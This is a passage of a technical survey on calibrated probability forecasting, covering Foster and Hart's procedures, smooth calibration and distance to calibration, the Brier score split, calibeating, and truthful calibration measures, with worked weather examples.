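In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart give a randomized procedure for yes/no events that they describe as simpler than all the earlier ones, including Foster's. The permitted forecasts are $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$. For each forecast $i/N$, the forecaster calculates the error $e(i)$, which is the level frequency minus $i/N$, or zero if she has never used that level. Then she does one of two things.

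1. If some error is exactly zero, she announces that forecast.
2. Otherwise, the error at 0 is positive and the error at 1 is negative. She finds the lowest level $j$ with a negative error, so that the level below it has a positive one, and draws her forecast with probabilities

$$P\left(\tfrac{j-1}{N}\right)=\frac{|e(j)|}{e(j-1)+|e(j)|},\qquad P\left(\tfrac{j}{N}\right)=\frac{e(j-1)}{e(j-1)+|e(j)|}.$$

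This rule compares each frequency with the forecast itself, whereas Foster's compares it with an interval around the forecast. Suppose $N=5$ and the errors at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 are 0.10, 0.15 and −0.10. The forecaster announces 0.2 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 with probability 0.6. Her average forecast is 0.32, which is where a straight line between the errors at 0.2 and 0.4 crosses zero.

The long-run expected score is at most $1/(2N)$. The proof follows the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the number of rounds at its level. Dividing this sum by $T$ gives the squared score $C_2$. If the forecaster announces $c$, which has a past error of $e$, and the outcome is $X$, the sum changes by

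$$2e(X-c)-e^2+\text{a remainder}.$$

The remainder is at most 1 the first time she uses a level, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on. Over $T$ rounds, the remainders add up to at most $(N+1)(1+\ln T)$, which is negligible compared with $T$.

The odds in step 2 make the expected value of $e$ zero. The expected value of $2e(X-c)$ is therefore the same whether or not it rains, and since the two forecasts are only $1/N$ apart, it is at most the expected value of $|e|/N$. In the example it is 0.024 for either outcome. Whatever the size of $e$, the quantity $|e|/N-e^2$ is never above $1/(4N^2)$, so

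$$\mathbb{E}[C_2]\le\frac{1}{4N^2}+\frac{(N+1)(1+\ln T)}{T}.$$

Because $C_1^2\le C_2$, the expected calibration score is at most the square root of the right-hand side. This square root tends to $1/(2N)$ as the number of rounds grows. With $N=10$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.052, of which 0.05 is the limit $1/(2N)$.

No procedure on this grid can guarantee a long-run error below $1/(2N)$, because if the chance of rain is always halfway between two permitted forecasts, every permitted forecast is off by at least that much. Achieving this bound also depends on using average errors. Foster and Hart note that if the forecaster instead sets her odds by the total surplus of rainy days at each level, the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$, which for $N=100$ is on the order of 0.1 instead of 0.005.

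### Two nearby forecasts in place of a draw

Gupta and Ramdas change the game so that the forecaster doesn't need to randomize. In each round she announces two forecasts at most $1/m$ apart, and the adversary sees both before choosing the outcome. Only the higher forecast counts towards her record if it rains, and only the lower one if it stays dry.

Her method is Foster's rule without the draw. If the frequency at some level is in its interval, she announces that level twice. Otherwise she announces the two neighbouring levels between which Foster's forecaster would randomize. A dry day then counts at the lower level, where it has rained too often, and a rainy day at the upper one, where it has rained too seldom, so the forecaster gains either way. A new error can arise only when a frequency leaves its interval or passes right across it, and then the total is at most 1. Adding up the $m$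 levels gives

$$\max\left(C_1-\frac1{2m},\,0\right)\le\frac mT.$$

For 100 levels and a million rounds, the right-hand side is 0.0001, while the gradient algorithm guarantees about 0.01. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that on a fixed grid, no forecaster in the ordinary game can guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than order $1/\sqrt T$. The second forecast therefore improves the rate from $1/\sqrt T$ to $1/T$.

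They suggest reading the pair as an interval forecast, such as a 30–50% chance of rain, and consider this about as useful to a layperson as a single number. But a sensible interval forecast can score very badly in this game. If the chance of rain is 40% every day and the forecaster always says 30–50%, every rainy day counts as a forecast of 0.5 and every dry day as a forecast of 0.3. Her score is about $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.3=0.38$. The algorithm avoids this by mixing different pairs with single forecasts, so that each level receives both rainy and dry days. Its low score is for a record that nobody could have written down before knowing the outcomes.

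### The jump in the score

Forecasts must be randomized because the calibration score is discontinuous. Suppose it rains on exactly half of $T$ days and the forecaster says 1/2 every day. Her cumulative calibration error is zero. Now add a different amount, as small as we like, to each forecast. Each forecast value is then used on only one day, so the frequency of rain at that value is 0 or 1, about 1/2 away from the forecast, and the cumulative error jumps to about $T/2$. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) uses this example to argue for a different measure.

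The adversary who chooses rain below 50% exploits the same jump. In their 2018 paper, Foster and Hart suggest that the forecaster say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The weather then alternates between dry and rainy, so it rains on half of the days, which is close to every forecast. The calibration score is still about 0.5, because it scores the 50.01% days and the 49.99% days separately. A measure that almost fully combined the two groups would be near zero.

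### Weights that change gradually

The smooth calibration error replaces separate levels with weights. Each possible forecast $p$ receives a weight $g(p)$ between −1 and 1, and the error is the largest total that any permitted choice of weights can produce:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_g\ \sum_{t=1}^T g(f_t)\,(X_t-f_t).$$

The function $g$ must be 1-Lipschitz, so the weights of two forecasts can't differ by more than the distance between the forecasts. Without this restriction, the largest total would be the cumulative calibration error, as it was for the best fixed weights in the gradient algorithm.

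In an example from Foster and Hart, a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, 80 of them rainy. The first group has about 50 fewer rainy days than forecast and the second about 50 more, so the cumulative calibration error is about 100. The smooth error gives the two groups weights that can differ by at most 0.0002, so the shortfall and the surplus almost cancel, and the error is only 0.02.

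In the earlier 100-day record, the surplus of 6 rainy days at 0.3 and the shortfall of 3 at 0.5 occur at forecasts that are further apart. The best weights are 1 and 0.8, which give a smooth error of $6-0.8\times3=3.6$, compared with a cumulative calibration error of 9.

With smooth calibration, small changes in the forecasts have small effects on the calibration error. Qiao and Zheng show that if the changes add up to $\delta$ over the whole record, the error changes by at most $2\delta$.

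Overlapping bins are another way to remove the jump. Each forecast is divided among several bins. Bin $i$ receives a share $w_i(p)$ of forecast $p$, the shares add up to 1, and each share changes continuously with $p$. Foster and Hart define the score as

$$\sum_i\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_i(f_t)\,(X_t-f_t)\right|.$$

Suppose that the bins are centred on multiples of 0.1 and a forecast between two centres is divided according to its distance from each. A forecast of 0.46 then counts 40% towards the bin at 0.4 and 60% towards the bin at 0.5. If a forecaster says 0.46 on 50 rainy days and 0.54 on 50 dry ones, the bins look like this:

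| Bin | Share of each 0.46 | Share of each 0.54 | Weighted surplus of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | $50\times0.4\times0.54=10.8$ |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $16.2-16.2=0$ |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | $-50\times0.4\times0.54=-10.8$ |

The score is $21.6/100=0.216$. As the 50 rainy forecasts move from 0.46 to 0.44, the score rises gradually to 0.326. With ordinary bins, the same change made the sum of the gaps jump from 0 to 0.55.

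A forecaster is continuously calibrated if this score tends to zero for every choice of continuous shares, however narrow the bins. Narrow enough bins reveal errors that she keeps repeating. For example, forecasts of 0.499 on the rainy days and 0.501 on the dry ones score only about 0.005 with the bins above, but bins 100 times narrower separate the two forecasts and give a score of about 0.5.

Sham Kakade and Foster introduced an older notion, weak calibration. It also uses continuous weights that add up to 1, but fixes them in advance for a chosen precision. Foster and Hart prove that continuous calibration implies both weak and smooth calibration. They also prove that the score with overlapping bins never exceeds the ordinary calibration score, so a forecaster who brings the ordinary score to zero also brings the overlapping-bin score to zero.

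### Why a single forecast is then enough

With overlapping bins, the forecaster can do without the random draw. Let $G_i$ be the weighted surplus of rainy days in bin $i$ so far. For any possible forecast $c$, define

$$\varphi(c)=\sum_i w_i(c)\,G_i,$$

which is positive if it has rained too often after forecasts near $c$. The forecaster has three cases.

1. If $\varphi(0)\le0$, she announces 0.
2. Otherwise, if $\varphi(1)\ge0$, she announces 1.
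3. Otherwise $\varphi$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between, and she announces a forecast where it is zero.

In all three cases $\varphi(c)(X-c)$ is zero or negative, whether or not it rains. The sum of the squares of the $G_i$ therefore rises by at most 1 per round, and with $k$ bins the score after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{k/T}$. With 11 bins and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.033. The forecaster makes no random draws, so the bound holds with certainty for every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary knows each forecast before choosing the outcome.

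When forecasts are restricted to a grid, the error can be positive at 0.2 and negative at 0.4, with no permitted forecast between them where it is zero, so the forecaster has to randomize. With overlapping bins, she can announce the point where the error crosses zero, such as 0.32, because that forecast counts partly towards each of the neighbouring bins.

She can also make the division at random. When her method gives 0.32, she can announce 0.2 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 with probability 0.6. Over many rounds, each level gets about the same share of days as the bin would have, so she is approximately calibrated in the ordinary sense. Perchet considers this conversion, which he credits to Kakade and Foster, more surprising than the existence of deterministic methods.

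Foster's 1999 rule also works with leaked forecasts if we judge it by smooth calibration. Foster and Hart (2018) explain that the rule randomizes only between very close forecasts, so an adversary who sees the draw learns little that affects the smooth score.

Finding the crossing point is easy for a yes/no event, but with more outcomes the forecaster has to find a fixed point of a function of several variables. Elad Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012), showed that a method for weak calibration can be used to find approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists believe that no efficient general method exists for finding even approximate equilibria. Ordinary randomized calibration only requires solving a minimax problem in each round, which is much easier.

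### The cost of cancelling errors

Smoother measures can hide errors that matter to people who use the forecasts. A traveller who loses 3 by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet does better to carry one when the chance of rain is above 30%. If the traveller trusts the forecasts in the earlier record, which were 30.01% and 29.99%, they lose 600 by carrying the umbrella on the 200 days with the higher forecast and 800 by getting wet on the 80 rainy days with the lower one. The total loss is 1,400. Always carrying the umbrella or never carrying it would each lead to a loss of only 900, and doing the opposite of what the forecasts suggest would reduce the loss to 400.

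*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasts with an arbitrarily small smooth calibration error can give a user who follows them an average loss of 1, while a user who first translates them into other probabilities has a loss of 0.

They describe a remedy from earlier work by Jason Hartline and co-workers, which is to add random noise to each forecast before acting on it. A traveller who adds a random amount between −5 and 5 percentage points carries the umbrella about half the time on either forecast. The expected cost falls from 1,400 to about 900, the same as with the calibrated forecast of 30% every day. In general, noise of about the square root of the average smooth error per round brings the user's loss close to that of the nearest calibrated forecasts, with a remaining difference of the same order as the noise.

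In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that continuous calibration loses little of a forecast's value, because near the threshold it hardly matters which action the user takes. This is convincing for somebody whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, but it doesn't help the traveller with a sharp threshold, because it rained 5% of the time after one forecast and 80% of the time after the other, both far from 30%.

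### Distance to calibration

Another measure is how much the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Jarosław Błasiok and co-workers proposed it for populations in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). Qiao and Zheng's version for a sequence is

$$\mathrm{CalDist}=\min_q\sum_{t=1}^T|f_t-q_t|,$$

where $q$ ranges over all sequences of forecasts that are perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred. For the record with 30.01% and 29.99%, changing every forecast to 30% is enough, because it rained on 90 of the 300 days. The total change is 0.03.

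The distance is never above the cumulative calibration error, since replacing each forecast with its level frequency always gives a calibrated sequence. It can be much smaller. For the 100-day record, that replacement changes the forecasts by a total of 9, but a smaller change also works. Moving six of the rainy days from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves the 0.5 level with 13 rainy days out of 26 and the 0.3 level with 9 out of 24, so the remaining 0.3 forecasts change to 0.375. The total change is $6\times0.2+24\times0.075=3$. This is the minimum, because calibrated forecasts must add up to 47, the number of rainy days, and the original ones add up to 44. But this method selects six days because they turned out to be rainy, which no forecaster could have done in advance.

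The lower distance to calibration is a variant that lets a day be split among several forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 0.49 on two days and 0.51 on two others, and each pair has one rainy day. Without splitting, the nearest calibrated sequence is 0.5 on all four days, at a distance of 0.04. With splitting, she can move 2% of a rainy day from 0.49 to 0.51 and 2% of a dry day from 0.51 to 0.49. Both forecasts are then exactly calibrated, and the distance falls to 0.0008.

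In a large population, splitting can correspond to moving a few of the cases, though it sounds artificial for four days. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with forecasts just above and below 1/2 in which the true distance could be the larger value or the much smaller one, depending on information about the cases that isn't in the forecasts or outcomes.

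The smooth calibration error is between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. For sequences of $T$ rounds, the true distance isn't much larger than the lower distance. *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* (Wang and Yang, 2026) proves that the difference is at most $41\,T^{1/3}$ and at most the number of different forecasts. For a million rounds on a grid of 100 levels, the two distances differ by at most 100. Wang and Yang also cite an exact algorithm for the true distance, but it takes on the order of $T^4$ steps, or about a trillion for 1,000 rounds, while Foster's score needs only two counters for each level.

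### A deterministic forecaster with a distance of at most $2\sqrt T+1$

Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to calibration within order $\sqrt T$, but their proof relies on the minimax theorem and gives no practical method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a very simple one.

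The forecaster imagines a colleague who uses the grid $0, 1/m, \ldots, 1$ and can wait for the outcome before choosing between two neighbouring levels. Before each round, the colleague picks the two levels so that it has rained at least as often as forecast at the lower one and at most as often as forecast at the upper one. The colleague then chooses the upper level if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. As in Gupta and Ramdas's game, each new error is opposite to the accumulated error at its level, so no level's total ever exceeds 1 in absolute value. With $m+1$ levels, the colleague's cumulative calibration error is at most $m+1$.

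The real forecaster can't wait for the outcome, so she announces either of the two levels. She is never more than $1/m$ away from the colleague's forecast. Over $T$ rounds these differences add up to at most $T/m$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CalDist}\le\frac Tm+m+1.$$

With $m=\sqrt T$ the bound is $2\sqrt T+1$, or 2,001 for a million rounds. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those of the adversary who chooses rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. That adversary still forces a cumulative calibration error of at least 500,000 on the same forecasts. The best known guarantees for the level-by-level error are of order $T^{0.663}$ and require randomization.

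### Why the distance can't be much smaller

A forecaster can do better than order $\sqrt T$ on a sequence of fair coin tosses, so such a sequence doesn't prove that this order is the best possible. Suppose that after many forecasts of 0.5 there have been 50 more heads than forecast. The forecaster can say 0.51 for the next 5,000 tosses, which is expected to cancel the surplus. Those forecasts are slightly wrong, but so close to 0.5 that they add little to the smooth error. Qiao and Zheng showed that she can keep the expected distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$ by repeating such corrections. Their lower bound, of order $T^{1/3}$, uses an adversary who can stop tossing and repeat one outcome.

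In November 2026 Ji and Gu raised it to order $\sqrt T$ with an adversary who makes these corrections expensive. Let $S$ be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. While $S$ is between $-\sqrt T/3$ and $\sqrt T/3$, the adversary sets the chance of rain to

$$\frac12+\frac{3S}{4\sqrt T},$$

which is always between 1/4 and 3/4. If $S$ reaches either limit, the adversary stops randomizing. After a surplus it rains every day, and after a shortfall it stays dry, so $S$ can never move back towards zero. The smooth calibration error is then at least $\sqrt T/3$, because giving every forecast the same weight of 1 or −1 already produces that total.

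To avoid this, the forecaster has to correct $S$ along the way. After a surplus of rain, the actual chance is above 1/2 and she has to forecast more than that, while after a shortfall it is below 1/2 and she has to forecast less. Her high forecasts are too high and her low ones too low, so the errors add up when weighted by $g(p)=\frac12-p$.

Suppose $T$ is a million and $S$ is 100, so the chance of rain is 57.5%. A forecast of 58.5% reduces $S$ by 0.01 on average and adds $0.085\times0.01=0.00085$ to the weighted total. With a fair coin, a forecast of 51% also reduces $S$ by 0.01 on average but adds only $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$.

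Ji and Gu, who developed their proof ideas partly with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, conclude that every forecaster, including one who randomizes, has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T$ against this adversary. The expected distance to calibration is at least half that. For each forecaster, the same bounds also hold for some sequence of outcomes fixed in advance. Randomization can therefore improve the deterministic guarantee for the distance to calibration by at most a constant factor. That factor could still be large, since for a million rounds the lower bound on the distance is 29 and the upper bound is 2,001.

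## What a low calibration score does and does not show

A low calibration score shows that the events in a record happened about as often as the forecaster said, but not that she knew anything about them. We can separate calibration from knowledge by splitting the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, into two parts.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take the rounds at a single forecast level, with forecast $f$ and level frequency $\rho$. The squared error is $(1-f)^2$ when the event happens and $f^2$ when it doesn't, so its average at this level is

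$$\rho(1-f)^2+(1-\rho)f^2=(\rho-f)^2+\rho(1-\rho).$$

Now average over all the levels, weighting each by its share of the rounds:

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_i\left(\rho(i)-M(i)\right)^2I(i)}_{C_2}+\underbrace{\sum_i\rho(i)\left(1-\rho(i)\right)I(i)}_{R}.$$

The sum $C_2$ is the squared calibration score. The sum $R$ is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each level. $R$ is 0 if the days at each level are either all wet or all dry, and 0.25 if it rains on exactly half of the days at every level.

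For the 100-day record, $C_2=0.0165$ and $R=0.1895$, so the Brier score is 0.206. It rained on 47 of the 100 days. A forecaster who had said 47% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse Brier score, $0.47\times0.53\approx0.249$.

The refinement score depends only on how the forecasts group the days, not on the numbers attached to the groups. A forecaster who says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry day separates the days perfectly, so her refinement score is 0, but her squared calibration score is 1. The refinement score is also 0, regardless of skill, if the forecaster never repeats a number, because each group then contains a single day. The score is informative only if there are few groups compared with the number of days.

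### Alternating wet and dry days

Foster and Hart illustrate the split with weather that alternates, wet on odd days and dry on even ones. After an even number of days, three possible forecasters score as follows:

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | $C_2$ | $R$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

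Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second has noticed the pattern. A forecaster who says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry days is miscalibrated, but her forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic than a constant 50%.

Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. But it has no fixed passing mark. If a fair coin decided the weather each day, nobody could get a long-run Brier score below 0.25, so 0.25 would be the best possible score there, while in a more predictable climate it could reflect ignorance. The score is useful for comparing forecasters on the same days.

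### A score that requires no knowledge of the weather

Foster's rule achieves a low calibration score without any knowledge of the weather, which raises doubt about whether a low score can identify an expert. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Foster and Hart (2021) call "forecasting" a misnomer for what methods like Foster's rule do and suggest "backcasting", because the methods only improve the past record.

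They also think we shouldn't be surprised by the good calibration of FiveThirtyEight or the "superforecasters" in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, since calibration is so easy to achieve for yes/no events. They suggest that somebody check whether these forecasters deliberately balance new errors against old ones, but don't claim that they do.

A bad calibration score is more informative than a good one. Foster and Hart consider miscalibration one of the most embarrassing mistakes a statistician can make. Nobody blames her for missing an obscure combination of variables that predicts better, but if just tripling her forecasts would improve them, people will question whether she checked them.

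Could a stricter test expose the forecaster who knows nothing? In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) treat a test as a betting strategy. When the forecaster says 30%, a sceptic may buy or sell tickets for 0.30 each, and each ticket pays 1 if it rains. In the 100-day record, buying one ticket on each 30% day would have cost 9 and paid 15, while selling one on each 50% day would have brought in 10 and cost 7. The total profit of 9 equals the cumulative calibration error.

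The sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and may never risk going into debt. The forecasts fail the test if this capital grows without limit. Bets can depend on the whole history, so the sceptic can exploit much more than miscalibration. On the alternating days, a sceptic who buys tickets on odd days and sells them on even days would gain without limit against the forecaster who always says 50%.

Vovk and Shafer prove that a forecaster who knows the sceptic's strategy can pass the sceptic's test. Before each round the sceptic announces how many tickets $S(p)$ to buy at each possible forecast $p$, which gives a gain of $S(p)(X-p)$. If the forecaster knew the chance of rain, she could announce it and make the expected gain zero. The minimax theorem implies that, even without knowing that chance, she can randomize her forecast to keep the expected gain as small as she likes whether or not it rains.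 She sets a limit on the expected gain in each round and makes the limits shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Because a sceptic can divide the capital among many strategies, the forecaster can also pass a whole list of tests at once.

As with calibration, whoever picks the outcomes must not see the forecaster's random draw. Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future". On the alternating days she would end up announcing 100% and 0%, but she would have learned the pattern from the sceptic's bets.

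To prevent this kind of manipulation, a test needs either more information from the forecaster or stronger assumptions about the outcomes. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but the test examines her whole theory, not only the forecasts she made. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test that needs only those forecasts, but it assumes that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. That assumption rules out wet spells, seasons and an adversary who chooses the outcomes.

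### Calibeating

Foster and Hart respond to the objection by asking whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster can change every 70% to 40%. Doing the same at every forecast level reduces $C_2$ to zero and leaves $R$ unchanged, so the Brier score falls by exactly the original value of $C_2$.

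"Calibeating" means achieving this reduction in real time. Given a reference forecaster, the goal is a Brier score no higher than her refinement score, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run. Foster and Hart do it with a very simple rule, which replaces each of her forecasts by the frequency of the event on the earlier rounds when she made the same forecast. The first time she uses a number, any replacement will do. Here are eight days, with 0.5 as the replacement for a new number:

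| Day | Reference forecast | Earlier days with that forecast | New forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | none | 0.5 | dry |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 of 1 rainy | 0 | rain |
| 3 | 0.2 | none | 0.5 | dry |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 of 2 rainy | 0.5 | dry |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 of 1 rainy | 0 | dry |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 of 3 rainy | 0.33 | dry |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1 of 4 rainy | 0.25 | rain |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 of 2 rainy | 0 | dry |

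After eight days the new forecasts are worse, with a Brier score of 0.30 against 0.22 for the reference forecaster. Most of the difference comes from day 2, when the rule gave a forecast of 0% based on one dry day.

Such mistakes become cheap as the record grows. Suppose a level has been used $n-1$ times, with an average outcome of $\bar x$, and the next outcome is $x$. The rule announces $\bar x$ and pays $(x-\bar x)^2$. The sum of squared deviations from the level's average, which determines the refinement score, rises by

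$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)(x-\bar x)^2.$$

The rule therefore pays at most $1/n$ more than the refinement score rises, on a cumulative scale. Since $1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n\le\ln n+1$, a reference forecaster who uses $k$ different numbers over $T$ rounds gives

$$0\le\text{Brier score of the rule}-R\le\frac{k(\ln T+1)}{T},$$

where $R$ is her refinement score. If the frequencies in the example persisted for 1,000 days, the reference forecaster's Brier score would still be about 0.221 and her refinement score 0.15. The rule's Brier score would be at most 0.166.

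No method can guarantee an error of a smaller order than $(\ln T)/T$. Chen and colleagues explain this rate by showing that calibeating is equivalent to regret minimization. The learner runs a separate low-regret algorithm for each number the reference forecaster uses. Foster and Hart's rule is the special case in which each algorithm outputs the average outcome so far.

The simple rule is not necessarily calibrated. Suppose the reference forecaster always says 50% and the weather alternates, starting with a dry day. The rule gives 50% before every dry day and slightly less than 50% before every wet one, for example $49/99\approx49.5\%$ on day 100. Its Brier score approaches 0.25, as guaranteed, but its calibration score approaches 0.5.

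Foster and Hart also give a randomized procedure that is calibrated and calibeats at the same time. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a faster one. If the reference forecaster uses no more than about $1/\varepsilon$ different numbers, the new procedure reaches a calibration score of at most $\varepsilon$ and a calibeating error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ in about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^4$ for earlier methods. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

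They also proved that order $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are necessary even for the more modest goal of being calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ while keeping the Brier score at most $\varepsilon^2$ above the reference forecaster's. Calibration without this limit on the Brier score takes slightly fewer rounds.

### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Calibration is still useful. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in a new city. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can apply the same rule as at home, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. If they aren't, the traveller would first have to study the local forecaster's record.

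Foster and Hart report that a large online retailer had uncalibrated sales forecasts, and its purchasing team had learned to buy more than the forecast amounts. When the company switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team adjusted.

Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* makes the benefit precise using regret, which is how much more a user loses by trusting the forecasts than by following the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight, for turning forecasts into decisions. Suppose a traveller loses 4 by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet, so carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 40%. In the 100-day record, the traveller leaves it at home on the thirty 30% days and loses 150, but would have lost 120 by carrying it. On the twenty 50% days, they carry it and lose 80, but would have lost 70 by leaving it at home. They decide correctly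 at the other forecast levels, so the total regret is 40, or 0.4 per day.

The calibration score limits this regret. At a level where the traveller leaves the umbrella at home, carrying it would have saved $10\rho-4$ per day. Leaving it was the right decision given the forecast $f$, so $10f-4\le0$, and the saving is at most $10(\rho-f)$. The same reasoning applies at levels where they carry it. The average regret is therefore at most $10\,C_1$, which is 0.9 for this record.

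For other users, let $L(x,f)$ be the loss when the user makes the best decision for forecast $f$ and the outcome is $x$. Such a loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that announcing the true probability minimizes its expected value. Let $g(f)=L(1,f)-L(0,f)$ be the difference that rain makes to somebody who acts on $f$. For the traveller, it is 10 without the umbrella and 0 with it. Write $D(\rho,f)$ for the extra average loss from acting on $f$ when the frequency is $\rho$. Neither $D(\rho,f)$ nor $D(f,\rho)$ can be negative, so

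$$D(\rho,f)\le D(\rho,f)+D(f,\rho)=(\rho-f)\left(g(f)-g(\rho)\right)\le M\,|\rho-f|,$$

where $M$ is the largest possible difference between two values of $g$. Averaging over the levels gives

$$\text{average regret}\le M\,C_1\le M\sqrt{C_2}.$$

The last step uses the earlier inequality $C_1^2\le C_2$. The left-hand side is the calibration score for this user's own scoring rule, because the best rule in hindsight treats each forecast as the level frequency. So if the squared calibration score tends to zero, every bounded calibration score of this kind does too, and no user with a bounded utility has any regret in the long run. Foster and Hart also prove the converse. On a fixed grid, the guarantee allows a regret of up to $M/(2m)$, which is 0.05 per day for the traveller with $m=100$.

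But having no regret doesn't mean the forecasts were useful. On the alternating days, a traveller who hears 50% every morning always carries the umbrella and loses 4 per day. With forecasts of 100% and 0%, they would lose only 2 per day on average. The traveller has no regret in either case, because regret compares only rules that use the forecasts they actually heard.

### When a better Brier score leads to worse decisions

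Calibeating doesn't benefit every user equally. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them rainy, and two perfectly calibrated forecasters, here called Anna and Ben. Anna gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, and it rains on one of them. She gives 80% on the other five, and it rains on four. Ben gives 50% on six days, and it rains on three. He is certain and correct on the remaining four. Anna's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.15, so Ben calibeats Anna.

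Consider a user who has to guess each day whether it will rain. The user makes two wrong guesses in ten days by following Anna and three by following Ben, since half of the guesses on the 50% days will be wrong, so this user should prefer Anna.

All calibration scores are zero when the forecasts equal the frequencies, so a single bound works for everyone. A refinement score measures how useful a particular way of sorting the days is, and users can disagree about that because some benefit most from a few forecasts that are certain and others from moderately good information every day.

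The simple calibeating rule works for every scoring rule that changes gradually with the forecast, but it can fail for people who use the forecast with a sharp threshold. In the alternating example that starts with a dry day, someone who predicts rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% would be wrong every day.

To fix this, Foster and Hart sort the days by both forecasts and require calibration within each combination. Ben fails this test because it never rained on the days when he said 50% and Anna said 20%. If a forecaster passes, every user with a bounded utility who follows his forecasts gets at least the average utility of following the reference forecaster plus the regret of following her, up to a small error.

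### Repairing the record instead of telling the truth

A forecaster who knows the chance of rain may have a reason to announce a different one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the chances minimizes her expected error by announcing them. The paper shows that the usual calibration measures are far from truthful.

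Their main example is a compact version of the repair trick that made it hard to raise the lower bound on calibration error. In each block of three days, a fair coin decides whether the first day is wet or dry, the second day is always dry, and the third is always wet. Over 300 days, an honest forecaster typically gets a calibration score of about 0.013 because of chance variation in the 100 coin tosses.

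A strategic forecaster gets a calibration score of exactly zero by saying 50% on the first day of each three-day block and again on whichever of the other two days will have the opposite weather. The second 50% misleads her listeners, because she already knows that day's weather. Her Brier score is 0.167, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's 0.083.

Cheating is even simpler in the sampling setting. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the error under any calibration measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes. A doctor with good estimates of each patient's risk could therefore look better calibrated by giving every patient the average of those estimates.

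### Measures that reward honesty

Hartline and colleagues also designed a measure that removes this incentive. For each threshold between 0 and 1, they divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each group they add up the differences between forecast and outcome and square the total. Then they add the two squares, divide by $T^2$ and average over all thresholds.

To see why honesty is optimal, suppose the true probabilities are $p_t$ and the outcomes are independent. For forecasts $r_t$ in one group,

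$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(\sum_t(r_t-Y_t)\Bigr)^2\right]=\Bigl(\sum_t(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_tp_t(1-p_t).$$

If the forecasts are honest, the squared sum on the right is zero. The remaining term comes from luck, and its total over both groups is the same however the cases are divided. This isn't true of the squared calibration score $C_2$, because it also divides each level's square by the number of rounds at that level. Luck then adds roughly $p(1-p)/T$ to the score for every level in use, so a forecaster can lower her expected score by using fewer levels.

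The argument requires forecasts that don't react to earlier outcomes. Gokul, Hu and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) that no exactly truthful measure for sequential forecasting can be both complete and sound. A measure is complete if the error it assigns to calibrated forecasts goes to zero as the record grows, and sound if the error it assigns to miscalibrated forecasts doesn't.

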